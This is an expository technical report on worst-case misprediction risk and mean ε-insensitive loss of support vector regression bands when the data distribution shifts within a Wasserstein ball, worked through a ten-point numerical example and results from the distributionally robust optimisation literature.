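# Worst-case error of support vector regression under a Wasserstein transport budget

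## What does a support vector regression predictor promise, and how is its error measured?

Regression predicts a number, such as the lift on an aircraft, from other measurements, such as the angle at which the wing meets the air. Support vector regression is a regression method that can return a range instead of a single value, with a central prediction and a margin of fixed size on either side. A user fits the range to examples and then relies on it for new cases. If the new cases come from a different source than the examples, the range may miss the true value more often or by more. Its worst-case error under a transport budget is the largest error it can have when the budget, a single number, limits how far apart the two sources may be.

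### Training the prediction band

The inputs are a list of numbers, u, and the outcome is y. A linear predictor has a vector w of weights, one for each input, and an offset b. Its central prediction, called the regression function, is w·u + b, where w·u is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The residual is the outcome minus this prediction, y − w·u − b. The prediction band contains every pair (u, y) whose residual is at most γ in size, so γ is the half-width of the band.

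The user has N examples (uᵢ, yᵢ), independent draws from a distribution P that the user does not know. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, obtain w, b and γ together from one optimisation program:

minimise γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ Σ ξᵢ

subject to |yᵢ − w·uᵢ − b| − γ ≤ ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, for i = 1, …, N.

The first term penalises a wide band. The second is the squared length of the weight vector times a positive constant τ, and it penalises steep functions, which tend to follow the noise in the examples. The variables ξᵢ let the band leave some examples out. Each ξᵢ is zero if example i lies inside the band, and otherwise equals the example's vertical distance to the band. The constant ρ is the penalty for each unit of that distance.

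How ρ trades width against points left outside follows from an argument by Schölkopf, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Shrinking the Tube*, an early source of the version with adjustable width. Hold w and b fixed and widen the band by a very small amount h. The first term grows by h, while each point outside comes closer to the band by h and saves ρh. Widening therefore lowers the total as long as more than 1/ρ points lie outside, and at the optimum at most 1/ρ of them do. Narrowing the band saves h and costs ρh for every point outside or exactly on the edge, so at least 1/ρ points lie on the edge or beyond it, provided that γ is above zero. (Schölkopf and colleagues express the limit as a fraction ν of the examples; in the program above, ν is 1/(ρN).)

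The results of Campi and colleagues fit this rule. They trained the band on 500 noisy points from the sinc curve, a wave that dies away on both sides of a central peak. With ρ = 4, the limit 1/ρ is 0.25, less than one point, so the band had to contain all 500, and γ was 0.3765. With ρ = 0.05, the limit is 20 points. The band left out 19 points, fewer than 4% of the examples, and had two more on its edge. Its width shrank by almost half, with γ falling to 0.1998.

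The trade-off becomes less favourable as ρ shrinks. In a similar experiment with 2,000 points, *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) reports fifteen training runs with ever smaller ρ. The first reductions made the band much narrower with a moderate rise in the chance of error, but later ones narrowed it only a little and made errors much more likely.

An older version, by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, has a half-width ε that the user fixes beforehand. Training then minimises ‖w‖²/2 plus a constant C times the average distance by which the examples fall outside. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that the two versions give the same function if they use the same C and the user sets ε to the half-width that the adjustable version finds, but that value is hard to know in advance. In their test on the sinc curve, ε = 0.2 suited neither noise-free data nor data with noise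 of standard deviation 1, whereas the adjustable half-width went to 0 for the noise-free data and 1.19 for the noisy data.

The sinc experiments used the kernel version of the method, since a straight line fits a wave poorly. This version maps the inputs into a richer space with a function φ and fits a linear function there, which can be a curve in the original inputs. Training needs only the kernel K(u, u′), the inner product of φ(u) and φ(u′), so there is no need to compute φ itself.

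### Two measures of error

The band amounts to a promise that the outcome will lie within γ of the regression function. Training gives γ, but it does not directly show how often the promise fails, because that depends on the unknown P.

An outcome outside the band is a misprediction, and the risk of the predictor is the probability of one:

risk = P{ |y − w·u − b| > γ }.

This definition comes from Campi and colleagues and is now used well beyond regression. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for optimisation from sampled data, applies it to any decision that a newly drawn case can make inappropriate.

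The other measure, the mean loss, accounts for how far the outcome misses. It is the expected value under P of the ε-insensitive loss, max{0, |y − w·u − b| − ε}, which is zero inside a band of half-width ε and equals the vertical overshoot outside it. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) presents support vector regression as minimising the average ε-insensitive loss over the training examples. Setting ε = γ makes both measures refer to the same band. The risk is a pure number between 0 and 1, while the mean loss has the units of the outcome and no upper limit.

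In what follows, "risk" always means the misprediction probability, although Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) use it for the expected loss in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

The two measures can rank predictors differently. Suppose there are ten equally likely cases and two predictors with bands of the same width. The first band misses two outcomes by 0.01 each, so its risk is 0.2 and its mean loss is 0.002. The second misses one outcome by 1, so its risk is 0.1 and its mean loss is 0.1. The second predictor therefore has half the risk but fifty times the mean loss. Which measure is more useful depends on the application. Risk suits a machine part with a fixed tolerance, because a part that exceeds it does not fit and the size of the excess matters little. Mean loss suits an electricity supplier that has to buy whatever it failed to forecast, because its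 cost depends on the size of the miss.

### Why fresh data from the old distribution are not enough

Predictors are usually tested on examples that were not used in training. If these examples come from P, the share mispredicted approaches the risk under P as the number of examples grows. It need not approach the out-of-distribution risk, which is the probability of misprediction under P′, the distribution of examples the predictor is used on.

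Suppose that γ = 0.5 and that every residual under P is +0.10. Fresh data from P show no mispredictions, and they would also show none if every residual were +0.49. If a sensor then drifts and reports every outcome 0.02 too high, the risk stays at zero in the first case but jumps to one in the second. The error rate on fresh data measures how often residuals fall outside γ, not how close they are to it. Examining the residuals would show how close they are, but not the size or direction of the drift, which depend on P′.

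Campi and colleagues give the example of a device that engineers design with simulator data and then use in the real world. They also used real data from flights in which NASA stalled a small remotely piloted aircraft. They trained a band on 1,350 points from twelve flights. It mispredicted 1.36% of outcomes (68) on 5,000 other points from the same flights, and 1.92% (96) on 5,000 points from four further flights that were nominally identical to the first twelve. The increase is modest, and four flights are a small sample of how flights vary, but the second error rate could not have been calculated from the first.

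Bounding the error under P′ with data from P alone therefore requires an assumption about how the two distributions differ. The assumption here is an upper limit on their Wasserstein distance.

### Norms, couplings and the Wasserstein distance

A distance between distributions is built from a distance between data points, which is defined here using a norm. A norm ‖·‖ assigns a length to every vector. Only the zero vector has length zero, multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the number's absolute value, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Examples include the Euclidean norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the largest of those absolute values. The distance between two data points (u, y) and (u′, y′) is the norm of their difference, with each point's inputs and outcome combined in one vector.

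The norm determines how a change in the inputs compares with a change in the outcome, even though the two may have quite different units. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues make this explicit in one variant, where each unit of change in the outcome has weight κ. If κ is infinite, only the inputs can move.

Every norm has a dual norm, which measures the coefficients of a linear function instead of the points it acts on:

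‖v‖\* = the largest value of v·x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of v is the most that the linear function with coefficients v can change when its argument moves by one unit. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the sum norm and the largest-entry norm are dual to each other. For example, a predictor with one input and w = 0.75 has the residual y − 0.75u − b, whose coefficients are −0.75 for the input and 1 for the outcome. Their Euclidean dual norm is √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25, so moving a data point by one unit changes its residual by at most 1.25. Lowering the input by 0.6 and raising the outcome by 0.8 achieves this maximum. Moving only the outcome by one unit changes the residual by 1.

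To get from points to distributions, think of P as a pile of earth and of P′ as the shape into which someone wants to bring it. A coupling of P and P′ is a joint distribution of two data points, δ and δ′, in which δ on its own follows P and δ′ on its own follows P′. It works as a transport plan: the probability it gives to a pair of places is the amount of mass that goes from the one to the other. Many plans turn P into P′, and the Wasserstein distance of type 1 is the average distance under the cheapest:

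W(P, P′) = the infimum, over all couplings, of the expected value of ‖δ − δ′‖.

For type p, with p at least 1, the definition takes the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance. Kuhn and colleagues trace the underlying transport problem to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and its modern form to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942. They also note that the result is a metric, meaning it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only for identical distributions.

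An example with three points on a line shows the effect of the type. Let P put mass 1/3 on each of the positions 0, 1 and 2, and let P′ put mass 1/3 on each of 1, 2 and 3.

| Transport plan | Average distance (type 1) | Root of the average squared distance (type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0→1, 1→2, 2→3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0→3, the other two stay | 1 | 1.73 |
| 0→3, 1→2, 2→1 | 1.67 | 1.91 |

The mean position has to rise from 1 to 2, so no plan has an average distance below 1. The type-1 and type-2 Wasserstein distances are both 1 here. But type 1 gives three short moves and one long move the same value, whereas type 2 gives the long move a much larger one. The type-2 distance between two distributions is always at least as large as the type-1 distance, so the same cap is stricter when applied to type 2. The rest of this report uses type 1 unless stated otherwise.

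The transport budget μ caps the Wasserstein distance between P and P′ (W(P, P′) ≤ μ). The distributions P′ that satisfy this bound form the Wasserstein ball of radius μ around P, and an adversary may choose any of them.

### A ten-point example

An example with ten data points shows how a budget affects each measure of error. The predictor has one input, with w = 0.75, b = 0 and γ = 0.5. For an input of 2, it predicts 1.5, with a band from 1.0 to 2.0. The distribution P gives each point mass 0.1, and both measures depend only on the sizes of the residuals.

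| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual size | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Loss (ε = γ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

These ten points are the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error. The predictor is given, and its training data does not matter. Only point 10 lies outside the band, by 0.10, so the misprediction probability is 0.1 and the mean loss is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01.

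Changing the residual of a single point can change one measure substantially while leaving the other almost the same. If the residual of point 9 grows from 0.45 to just over 0.50, the risk doubles to 0.2 and the mean loss hardly changes. If the residual of point 10 grows from 0.60 to 1.60 instead, the risk stays at 0.1 while the mean loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

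## How far can a transport budget raise the chance of misprediction?

In the ten-point example, moving point 9 by a very small amount doubled the risk. An adversary with a transport budget can look for such points and use the budget to move them. The worst-case risk is the highest misprediction probability among all the distributions that the budget allows.

### The Wasserstein ball and the worst-case risk

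The worst-case risk is the supremum of the misprediction probability over the Wasserstein ball of radius μ around P, meaning the smallest number that no distribution in the ball exceeds:

worst-case risk = sup { P′(|y − w·u − b| > γ) : W(P, P′) ≤ μ }.

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, interpret the radius as a transport budget. The budget limits the average distance moved over all the mass, not the length of any single move. With a budget of μ = 0.02, the adversary may move all the mass by 0.02, a tenth of it by 0.2, or a hundredth of it by 2.

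If the distribution encountered in use lies in the ball, its out-of-distribution risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk, but it can be much lower. Suppose a drifting sensor adds 0.02 to every outcome in the ten-point example. The drifted distribution is at Wasserstein distance 0.02 from the original, but the risk stays at 0.1 because the size of point 9's residual is still at most 0.47. The worst-case risk for the same budget is 0.325.

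The adversary could make different changes under another measure of difference. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. A ball of finite Kullback-Leibler radius around a distribution on ten points contains only distributions on those same points. The adversary could then make point 10 more frequent but could not push point 9 from 0.45 to 0.51. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show a further weakness with three greyscale images: a low-contrast photograph, the true image behind it, and a version too dark to make out. Measured from the photograph, the divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so a ball large enough to contain the true image also contains the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the true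 image (30.7) than for the dark one (84.0) because, unlike the divergence, it accounts for how close two shades of grey are.

### Distance to the edge

To find the worst case, the adversary needs to know how far each data point is from being mispredicted. Let r be the residual of a point, and move the point by a vector v that combines the changes in the inputs and the outcome. The residual then changes by (−w, 1)·v. By the definition of the dual norm, the size of this change is at most ‖(w, −1)‖\* times the length of v. (Reversing the signs of all the coefficients does not alter the norm.)

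A point inside the band has to gain γ − |r| in residual size before it reaches the edge. The move must therefore have length at least (γ − |r|)/‖(w, −1)‖\*, and a move in the most effective direction needs no more than that. This gives the distance to the edge:

d = max(0, γ − |y − w·u − b|) / ‖(w, −1)‖\*.

The maximum sets d to zero for points already outside the band. Chen and colleagues derive the same expression geometrically. The region outside the band consists of two half-spaces, one above it and one below, and d is the distance to the nearer one. The distance to each half-space is the remaining gap divided by the dual norm of that half-space's coefficients.

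With the Euclidean norm and w = 0.75, the divisor is 1.25, and the ten distances are as follows.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual size | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Distance d | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

With the same residuals and half-width, a steeper predictor puts points closer to the edge, because a small error in the input shifts the prediction by more. If w were 3 instead of 0.75, the divisor would be 3.16 and each distance to the edge would shrink by a factor of about 2.5.

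The formula is exact for linear predictors. With a kernel, the regression function has no single slope, but a bound on its steepness is enough. If the function changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance in the inputs, then d is at least (γ − |r|)/√(1 + L²) for every point inside the band. Replacing d with this lower bound can overstate the worst-case risk but not understate it, so the result is still a valid upper bound.

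### The nearest-first plan

Every unit of mass that leaves the band adds the same amount to the risk, but the budget needed to move it out depends on where it starts. The adversary therefore ignores points already outside and starts with the inside point that has the smallest d. It moves all of that point's mass just past the edge, then does the same for the next nearest point, until the remaining budget can't cover a whole point. It then moves only the fraction of the next point's mass that the budget covers.

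No other plan does better. If a plan moves mass out of the band from one point while an equal mass stays inside at a point nearer the edge, swapping the two frees budget and leaves the risk unchanged. Moving mass past the edge uses extra budget and raises the mean loss, but not the risk. Moves that end inside the band use budget without raising either.

For the ten-point example with μ = 0.02, the plan runs as follows.

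| Point | Distance d | Mass moved | Cost | Budget left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none needed | 0 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.325 |

Moving all of point 7 would use 0.016 of the budget, but only 0.004 is left, so only a quarter of its mass moves. This means that a quarter of the cases that used to look like point 7 now fall outside the band, and the rest are unchanged. The budget has more than tripled the risk of misprediction, though the average movement is only 4% of the band's half-width.

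For N points of equal mass, the worst-case risk is (j + p)/N. Here j is the largest number of points whose distances, added from smallest to largest, sum to at most μN, and p is what remains of μN after subtracting those distances, divided by the next distance. If the budget covers all N points, the worst-case risk is 1. In the example, μN is 0.2, the three smallest distances sum to 0.16, and the next distance is also 0.16, so j = 3 and p = 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. Chen and colleagues state this result and credit it to Gao and Kleywegt and to Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016).

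The choice of norm affects how far the budget can raise the chance of misprediction, because it determines how much a unit of movement can increase the residual. The budget is again 0.02 in each row.

| How the adversary's moves are measured | Residual change per unit of movement | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, outcome fixed | 0.75 | 0.267 |
| Sum norm | 1 | 0.300 |
| Euclidean norm | 1.25 | 0.325 |
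| Largest-entry norm | 1.75 | 0.375 |

A value of μ therefore means little until the user has also stated the norm and the units of the data.

Reversing the calculation gives the budget needed to exceed a tolerable risk α. Putting a fraction α of the mass outside requires a budget of at least the sum of the αN smallest distances, divided by N. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a positive budget μ, the worst-case risk is at most α exactly when this minimum is at least μ. In the example, it takes a budget of 0.016 to reach a risk of 0.3, 0.052 to reach 0.5, and 0.212 to reach 1. They also point out that the test fails at μ = 0, because the minimum is always at least 0, even if the risk under P is already above α.

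Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, expresses the same condition using conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst fraction of cases. Here the worst cases are the points nearest the edge, and their average distance must be at least μ/α. For α = 0.3, the three nearest points have an average distance of 0.0533, which is 0.016/0.3. Points deep inside the band do not affect the condition.

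For a band that is already trained, calculating the worst-case chance of misprediction only requires sorting a list. Choosing w, b and γ to keep the worst-case risk below a limit is much harder. The exact formulations by Xie and by Chen and colleagues need a binary variable for every data point.

### The dual formula and the price of budget

The same number comes out of a minimisation over one variable, which also works when P is continuous and there is no list to sort:

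worst-case risk = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λμ + E[max(0, 1 − λd)] },

where the expectation is under P.

The variable λ acts as a price in a market where the adversary can buy and sell transport, paying λ per unit of mass times distance. Suppose that each unit of mass outside the band is worth 1 to the adversary. Moving a unit of mass a distance d to get it out of the band then earns 1 − λd, so the adversary moves only the points with d below 1/λ. The expectation in the formula is its total profit, and λμ is the value of its initial budget. At the minimising price, the adversary wants as much transport as the budget holds, whereas a lower price would make it want more and a higher price would leave some of the budget unused.

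In the example this multiplier is 1/0.16 = 6.25, where 0.16 is the distance of the point that the adversary splits. The first term is 6.25 × 0.02 = 0.125. In the second term, point 10 contributes 1, point 9 contributes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, point 8 contributes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the rest contribute nothing. Their sum is 2, and multiplying by the mass of 0.1 gives 0.2. The total is 0.325, as before. The multiplier is also the rate at which more budget raises the risk, so a further 0.001 of budget would add 0.00625.

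Half of the formula has a short proof. For any λ ≥ 0, and any move from a point δ to a point δ′,

(1 if δ′ is outside the band, otherwise 0) ≤ λ‖δ − δ′‖ + max(0, 1 − λd(δ)).

If δ′ is outside, the move has length at least d(δ), so the right-hand side is at least λd(δ) + 1 − λd(δ) = 1. If δ′ is inside, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is nonnegative. Averaging both sides over the optimal transport plan from P to P′ shows that the misprediction probability under P′ is at most λμ + E[max(0, 1 − λd)]. Every λ therefore gives a valid upper bound. In the example, λ = 5 gives 0.34 and λ = 10 gives 0.36.

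The other half is that the best λ leaves no gap, and this needs a theorem. Blanchet and Murthy prove it in a more general form. For a function f of the data point, the largest expected value of f over the Wasserstein ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λμ + E[ sup over x′ of ( f(x′) − λ‖x − x′‖ ) ] },

where x follows P. Setting f to 1 outside the band and 0 inside it turns the inner supremum into max(0, 1 − λd), since the best choice for a point inside is either to stay or to go to the nearest place outside.

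The theorem has three conditions. The data points must lie in a complete and separable metric space, which covers ordinary lists of numbers. The cost of a move must be non-negative, zero only when nothing moves, and lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a limit point is never above the values it approaches. Any norm meets this condition. The function f must have a finite expectation under P and be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a limit point is never below the values it approaches. P need not have a density or a bounded range.

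Gao and Kleywegt independently proved a very similar theorem, made public a few days later. Their theorem covers costs that are powers of a distance and functions that do not grow faster than the cost. Blanchet and Murthy remark that its proof seems to need a locally compact space, which would exclude some spaces of random paths. Here each data point is a finite list of numbers, so the space is locally compact and either theorem applies.

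Misprediction does not satisfy the condition on f, because a point exactly on the edge of the band counts as inside while points arbitrarily close to it count as outside. Gao and Kleywegt show that the worst-case probability is the same whether or not the edge belongs to the band, since the adversary can move points just beyond it. Xie applies the duality theorem directly to a strict inequality and wrongly calls its indicator upper semicontinuous, but Gao and Kleywegt's result repairs that step. Distributions in the ball can therefore bring the probability of misprediction arbitrarily close to 0.325, but none can reach it.

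Points on the edge also matter in practice, because training puts them there. When the ball is centred on the 500 sinc examples from the training run with ρ = 0.05, the misprediction probability is 19/500 with no budget. Two of the examples lie on the edge, so any positive budget raises the worst case to at least 21/500.

### The structure of a worst-case distribution

The nearest-first plan splits at most one point, which is a general feature of the problem. Gao and Kleywegt prove that when the centre is an empirical distribution with mass 1/N on each of N data points, and a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most N + 1 points. In it, N − 1 data points keep their mass undivided and at most one splits in two. The shares of mass that move are the unknowns of a linear program. Each share must lie between 0 and 1, and the budget is the only other constraint, so the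 program always has a solution with at most one fractional share.

If the edge counts as outside, a worst case exists, and in the example it puts mass in exactly eleven places. Points 1 to 6 and point 10 stay where they are with mass 0.1 each. Points 8 and 9 move to the edge. Point 7 keeps mass 0.075 and sends 0.025 to the edge.

The worst case is not always unique. When several points are at the distance where the budget runs out, the adversary can split any one of them. Blanchet and Murthy instead move the same share of each, which gives the same risk. A point in the middle of the band, like point 1, is equally near both edges, so the adversary can move it to either one.

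When P is continuous, there is usually no probability mass to split. Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case risk is then the probability, under P itself, that a data point is already outside the band or lies within a cut-off distance t of its edge. The cut-off is 1/λ at the minimising λ. Moving every point with d ≤ t to the edge uses exactly the budget μ, so μ equals the average of d over all cases, with d counted as zero wherever it exceeds t. For a linear predictor, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk of a narrower band with half-width γ − t‖(w, −1)‖\*. Anyone who can draw samples from P can estimate t from them and then count how many fall outside the narrower band, but with only a training set, they must first choose what to use as the centre in place of P.

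### Why small budgets do disproportionate harm

In the example, raising the risk by the first 0.1 takes 0.004 of budget, the next 0.1 takes 0.012, and the one after that takes 0.016. The nearest points are moved first, so the added risk per unit of budget is greatest at the start. For a continuous P, this ratio grows without bound as the budget shrinks toward zero. The following rule is derived from the dual formula rather than taken from the literature, though an upper bound of the same form has been published.

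Suppose that the mass inside the band and within a small distance t of the edge is about ct, for some constant c > 0. Moving all of it out costs the integral of cs from s = 0 to s = t, which is ct²/2. Setting this equal to μ gives t = √(2μ/c), and the mass that moves is ct. Hence

rise in risk ≈ √(2cμ).

The dual formula gives the same result. Near the edge, it adds two terms, λμ and c/(2λ), to the risk under P. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(c/(2μ)), where it equals √(2cμ). This λ is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the budget, and it grows without limit as μ goes to zero.

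Suppose a mass of 0.9, spread evenly over residual sizes from 0 to 0.5, replaces the nine inside points of the example. Its density is 1.8 per unit of residual. Moving a point one unit of distance can raise its residual by 1.25, so c = 1.8 × 1.25 = 2.25. A budget of 0.02 now raises the risk by √(2 × 2.25 × 0.02) = 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.4. A budget a hundred times smaller still raises it by 0.03. Holding the rise to 0.01 in this band, whose half-width is 0.5, would require a μ of about 0.00002.

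A gap in the data next to the edge would prevent this. If no mass inside the band lies within t of the edge, moving each unit of mass out uses at least t of the budget, and the rise is at most μ/t. The ten-point distribution has a gap of 0.04, so its risk rises by no more than 25μ. Training does not usually leave such a gap, because it narrows the band until the edge meets some examples.

The published bound comes from conformal prediction, which sets the width of a band from the residuals on held-out data. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much a shift can change the probability that an outcome falls inside the band. If the residual sizes have a density of at most L under the original distribution, the change is at most √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions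 of residual sizes. For a linear predictor, W is at most μ‖(w, −1)‖\*, because moving a data point by one unit changes its residual by at most ‖(w, −1)‖\*. In the evenly spread example, L is 1.8 and W is at most 0.025, so the bound is √(2 × 1.8 × 0.025) = 0.3, which the adversary can attain.

Xu and colleagues credit the underlying inequality to Ross, whose *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives it for the standard normal distribution, where the bound is about 0.89√W. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (Gaunt and Li, 2022) restates the general version, in which only one of the two distributions must have a bounded density. This weaker condition is essential here because the worst-case distribution concentrates mass at the edge and has no density there.

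The inequality holds for every half-width at once, so L has to bound the density everywhere, whereas c depends only on the density at the edge. If the residuals are normal with standard deviation 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the density of the residual sizes is about 23 times higher at zero than at the edge. For very small budgets, the published bound is then nearly five times the largest rise an adversary can cause.

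## How far can a transport budget raise the mean loss?

The worst-case mean loss is the supremum of the mean loss over the Wasserstein ball of radius μ around P, again with ε = γ. For a linear predictor and data that can take any values, the supremum has a short formula:

worst-case mean loss = mean loss under P + μ‖(w, −1)‖\*.

In the ten-point example, the mean loss is 0.01 and the dual norm is 1.25, so a budget of 0.02 raises the mean loss by 0.025, to 0.035. This rise depends only on the budget, the weights and the norm, so it is the same for every P, whereas the worst-case risk depended on how far each point was from the edge.

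### Why the mean loss cannot rise further

Moving a data point from δ to δ′ changes its residual by at most ‖(w, −1)‖\* times the length of the move. The loss changes by no more than the residual does, because it is flat inside the band and has slope 1 or −1 outside. Hence

loss(δ′) ≤ loss(δ) + ‖(w, −1)‖\* ‖δ − δ′‖.

A function is Lipschitz if it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, and the smallest such constant is its Lipschitz constant. Averaging this bound for the loss over an optimal transport plan from P to P′ shows that the mean loss under P′ is at most the mean loss under P plus ‖(w, −1)‖\* times the Wasserstein distance between P and P′, which is at most μ.

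This argument needs no duality theorem. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) use it in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* for a wide class of losses and transport costs. The loss need not be convex, and the Lipschitz inequality has to hold only for moves that start at a data point in the centre of the ball.

The dual formula gives the same number. If λ is below ‖(w, −1)‖\*, moving a point far enough raises its loss by more than λ times the distance moved, and the inner supremum is infinite. If λ is at or above that norm, no move does better than leaving the point in place. The minimum is therefore at λ = ‖(w, −1)‖\*, whatever the budget. In the example, each unit of budget adds 1.25 to the mean loss, whereas the rate for the risk starts at 25 per unit and has dropped to 6.25 by μ = 0.02.

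### How the adversary gets there

If some mass already lies outside the band, the adversary can push it further out in the direction that changes the residual fastest. In the example, the adversary moves point 10 by 0.2, which uses the whole budget of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The residual grows from 0.60 to 0.85, the loss from 0.10 to 0.35, and the mean loss from 0.01 to 0.035.

This distribution leaves the risk at 0.1. The nearest-first plan raises the risk to 0.325 but leaves the mean loss at almost exactly 0.01. The adversary cannot reach both worst cases with one budget, so a user who adds them together overstates the danger.

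When every point starts inside the band, the adversary must first move mass to the edge, which does not raise the loss. If point 10 had a residual of 0.45 instead of 0.60, the mean loss would be zero and the formula would give a worst case of 0.025. Moving a mass m from that residual by 0.02/m, the distance the budget allows, would produce a mean loss of 0.025 − 0.05m.

| Mass moved | Distance | New residual size | Mean loss |
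|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.0200 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.95 | 0.0245 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 25.45 | 0.02495 |

Moving less mass wastes less of the budget on reaching the edge of the insensitive tube, but the mass has to move further to use the whole budget. As the mass shrinks, the mean loss approaches 0.025 without reaching it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct a sequence of distributions like this for any convex Lipschitz loss of the residual. All the training examples stay in place except for a shrinking share of one, which moves further and further away.

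An adversary that must move training examples whole is as strong as this one if at least one example lies outside the band. Otherwise it can be weaker, and in the altered example it achieves only 0.020. This mostly does not happen with trained bands, because they have examples on or beyond the edge, and an example on the edge gains loss as soon as it moves outward. With such examples, and with the ball centred on the training data, a worst-case distribution exists and does not need extreme moves.

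### The theorem for support vector regression

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove the formula as a result about training. Their user chooses w to minimise the worst-case mean loss over a ball centred on the N training examples. If the inputs and the outcome can take any values, and a norm measures the moves, this problem is equivalent to

minimise (1/N) Σ max{0, |yᵢ − w·uᵢ| − ε} + μ‖(w, −1)‖\*.

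For other convex losses of the residual, the penalty also includes the loss's Lipschitz constant as a factor, which is 1 for the support vector regression loss. The cited result covers predictors without an offset b, but the argument still holds with one because an offset shifts all residuals equally.

The choice of norm enters through the dual norm alone. With μ = 0.02 in the ten-point example, the results are as follows.

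| How the adversary's moves are measured | Residual change per unit of movement | Worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, outcome fixed | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| Sum norm | 1 | 0.030 |
| Euclidean norm | 1.25 | 0.035 |
| Largest-entry norm | 1.75 | 0.045 |

The top row is for the variant that weights each unit of change in the outcome by κ, with κ infinite. The penalty is then μ‖w‖\*, or μ‖w‖ with the Euclidean norm, a standard way to discourage steep functions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues regard the assumption behind it as counterintuitive. If outcomes cannot move, every distribution in the ball has exactly the outcomes recorded in the training data, which rules out any new outcome value.

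A finite κ changes less than this objection suggests. The dual norm becomes the larger of ‖w‖\* and 1/κ, so the penalty differs from the infinite-κ case only when ‖w‖\* is below 1/κ. In the example, any κ above 1.33 gives a penalty of 0.025. In training, a finite κ affects only flat functions, because flattening a function no longer reduces the penalty once ‖w‖\* has fallen to 1/κ.

### Linear growth against square-root growth

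The mean loss rises in proportion to the budget. For a continuous P, the risk initially rises with the square root of the budget. The table applies both rules to the evenly spread version of the example.

| Budget μ | Rise in worst-case risk | Rise in worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.00025 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.25 |

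Cutting the budget from 0.02 to 0.0002 reduces the rise in the mean loss by a factor of 100, but the rise in the risk by a factor of only 10. With larger budgets, the risk reaches its maximum of 1 at μ = 0.18, while the mean loss has no upper limit. The risk is therefore the greater concern for a user who expects small shifts, and the mean loss for one who expects large shifts.

A bound on the mean loss limits how often large misses occur. The mean loss is at least a times the probability that an outcome lies more than a distance a beyond the edge. With the original ten points and μ = 0.02, at most 0.035/0.5 = 7% of outcomes can lie more than 0.5 beyond the edge. The exact worst case, from the nearest-first plan for a band of half-width 1, is 6.25%. This bound on frequency becomes useless as a approaches zero, so it cannot replace calculating the worst-case risk.

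### The penalty compared with the squared norm

Ordinary training penalises the squared length of w. Vapnik's version, with constant C, amounts to minimising the average loss plus ‖w‖²/(2C). With the Euclidean norm, the transport budget instead adds a penalty of μ√(1 + ‖w‖²).

For nearly flat functions, these two penalties agree up to a constant because √(1 + ‖w‖²) is close to 1 + ‖w‖²/2, and the budget that corresponds to C is about 1/C. For steep functions, the squared norm penalizes steepness far more than the worst-case mean loss warrants. At ‖w‖ = 0.75 the square root is 1.25 and its approximation is 1.28, but at ‖w‖ = 3 the values are 3.16 and 5.5.

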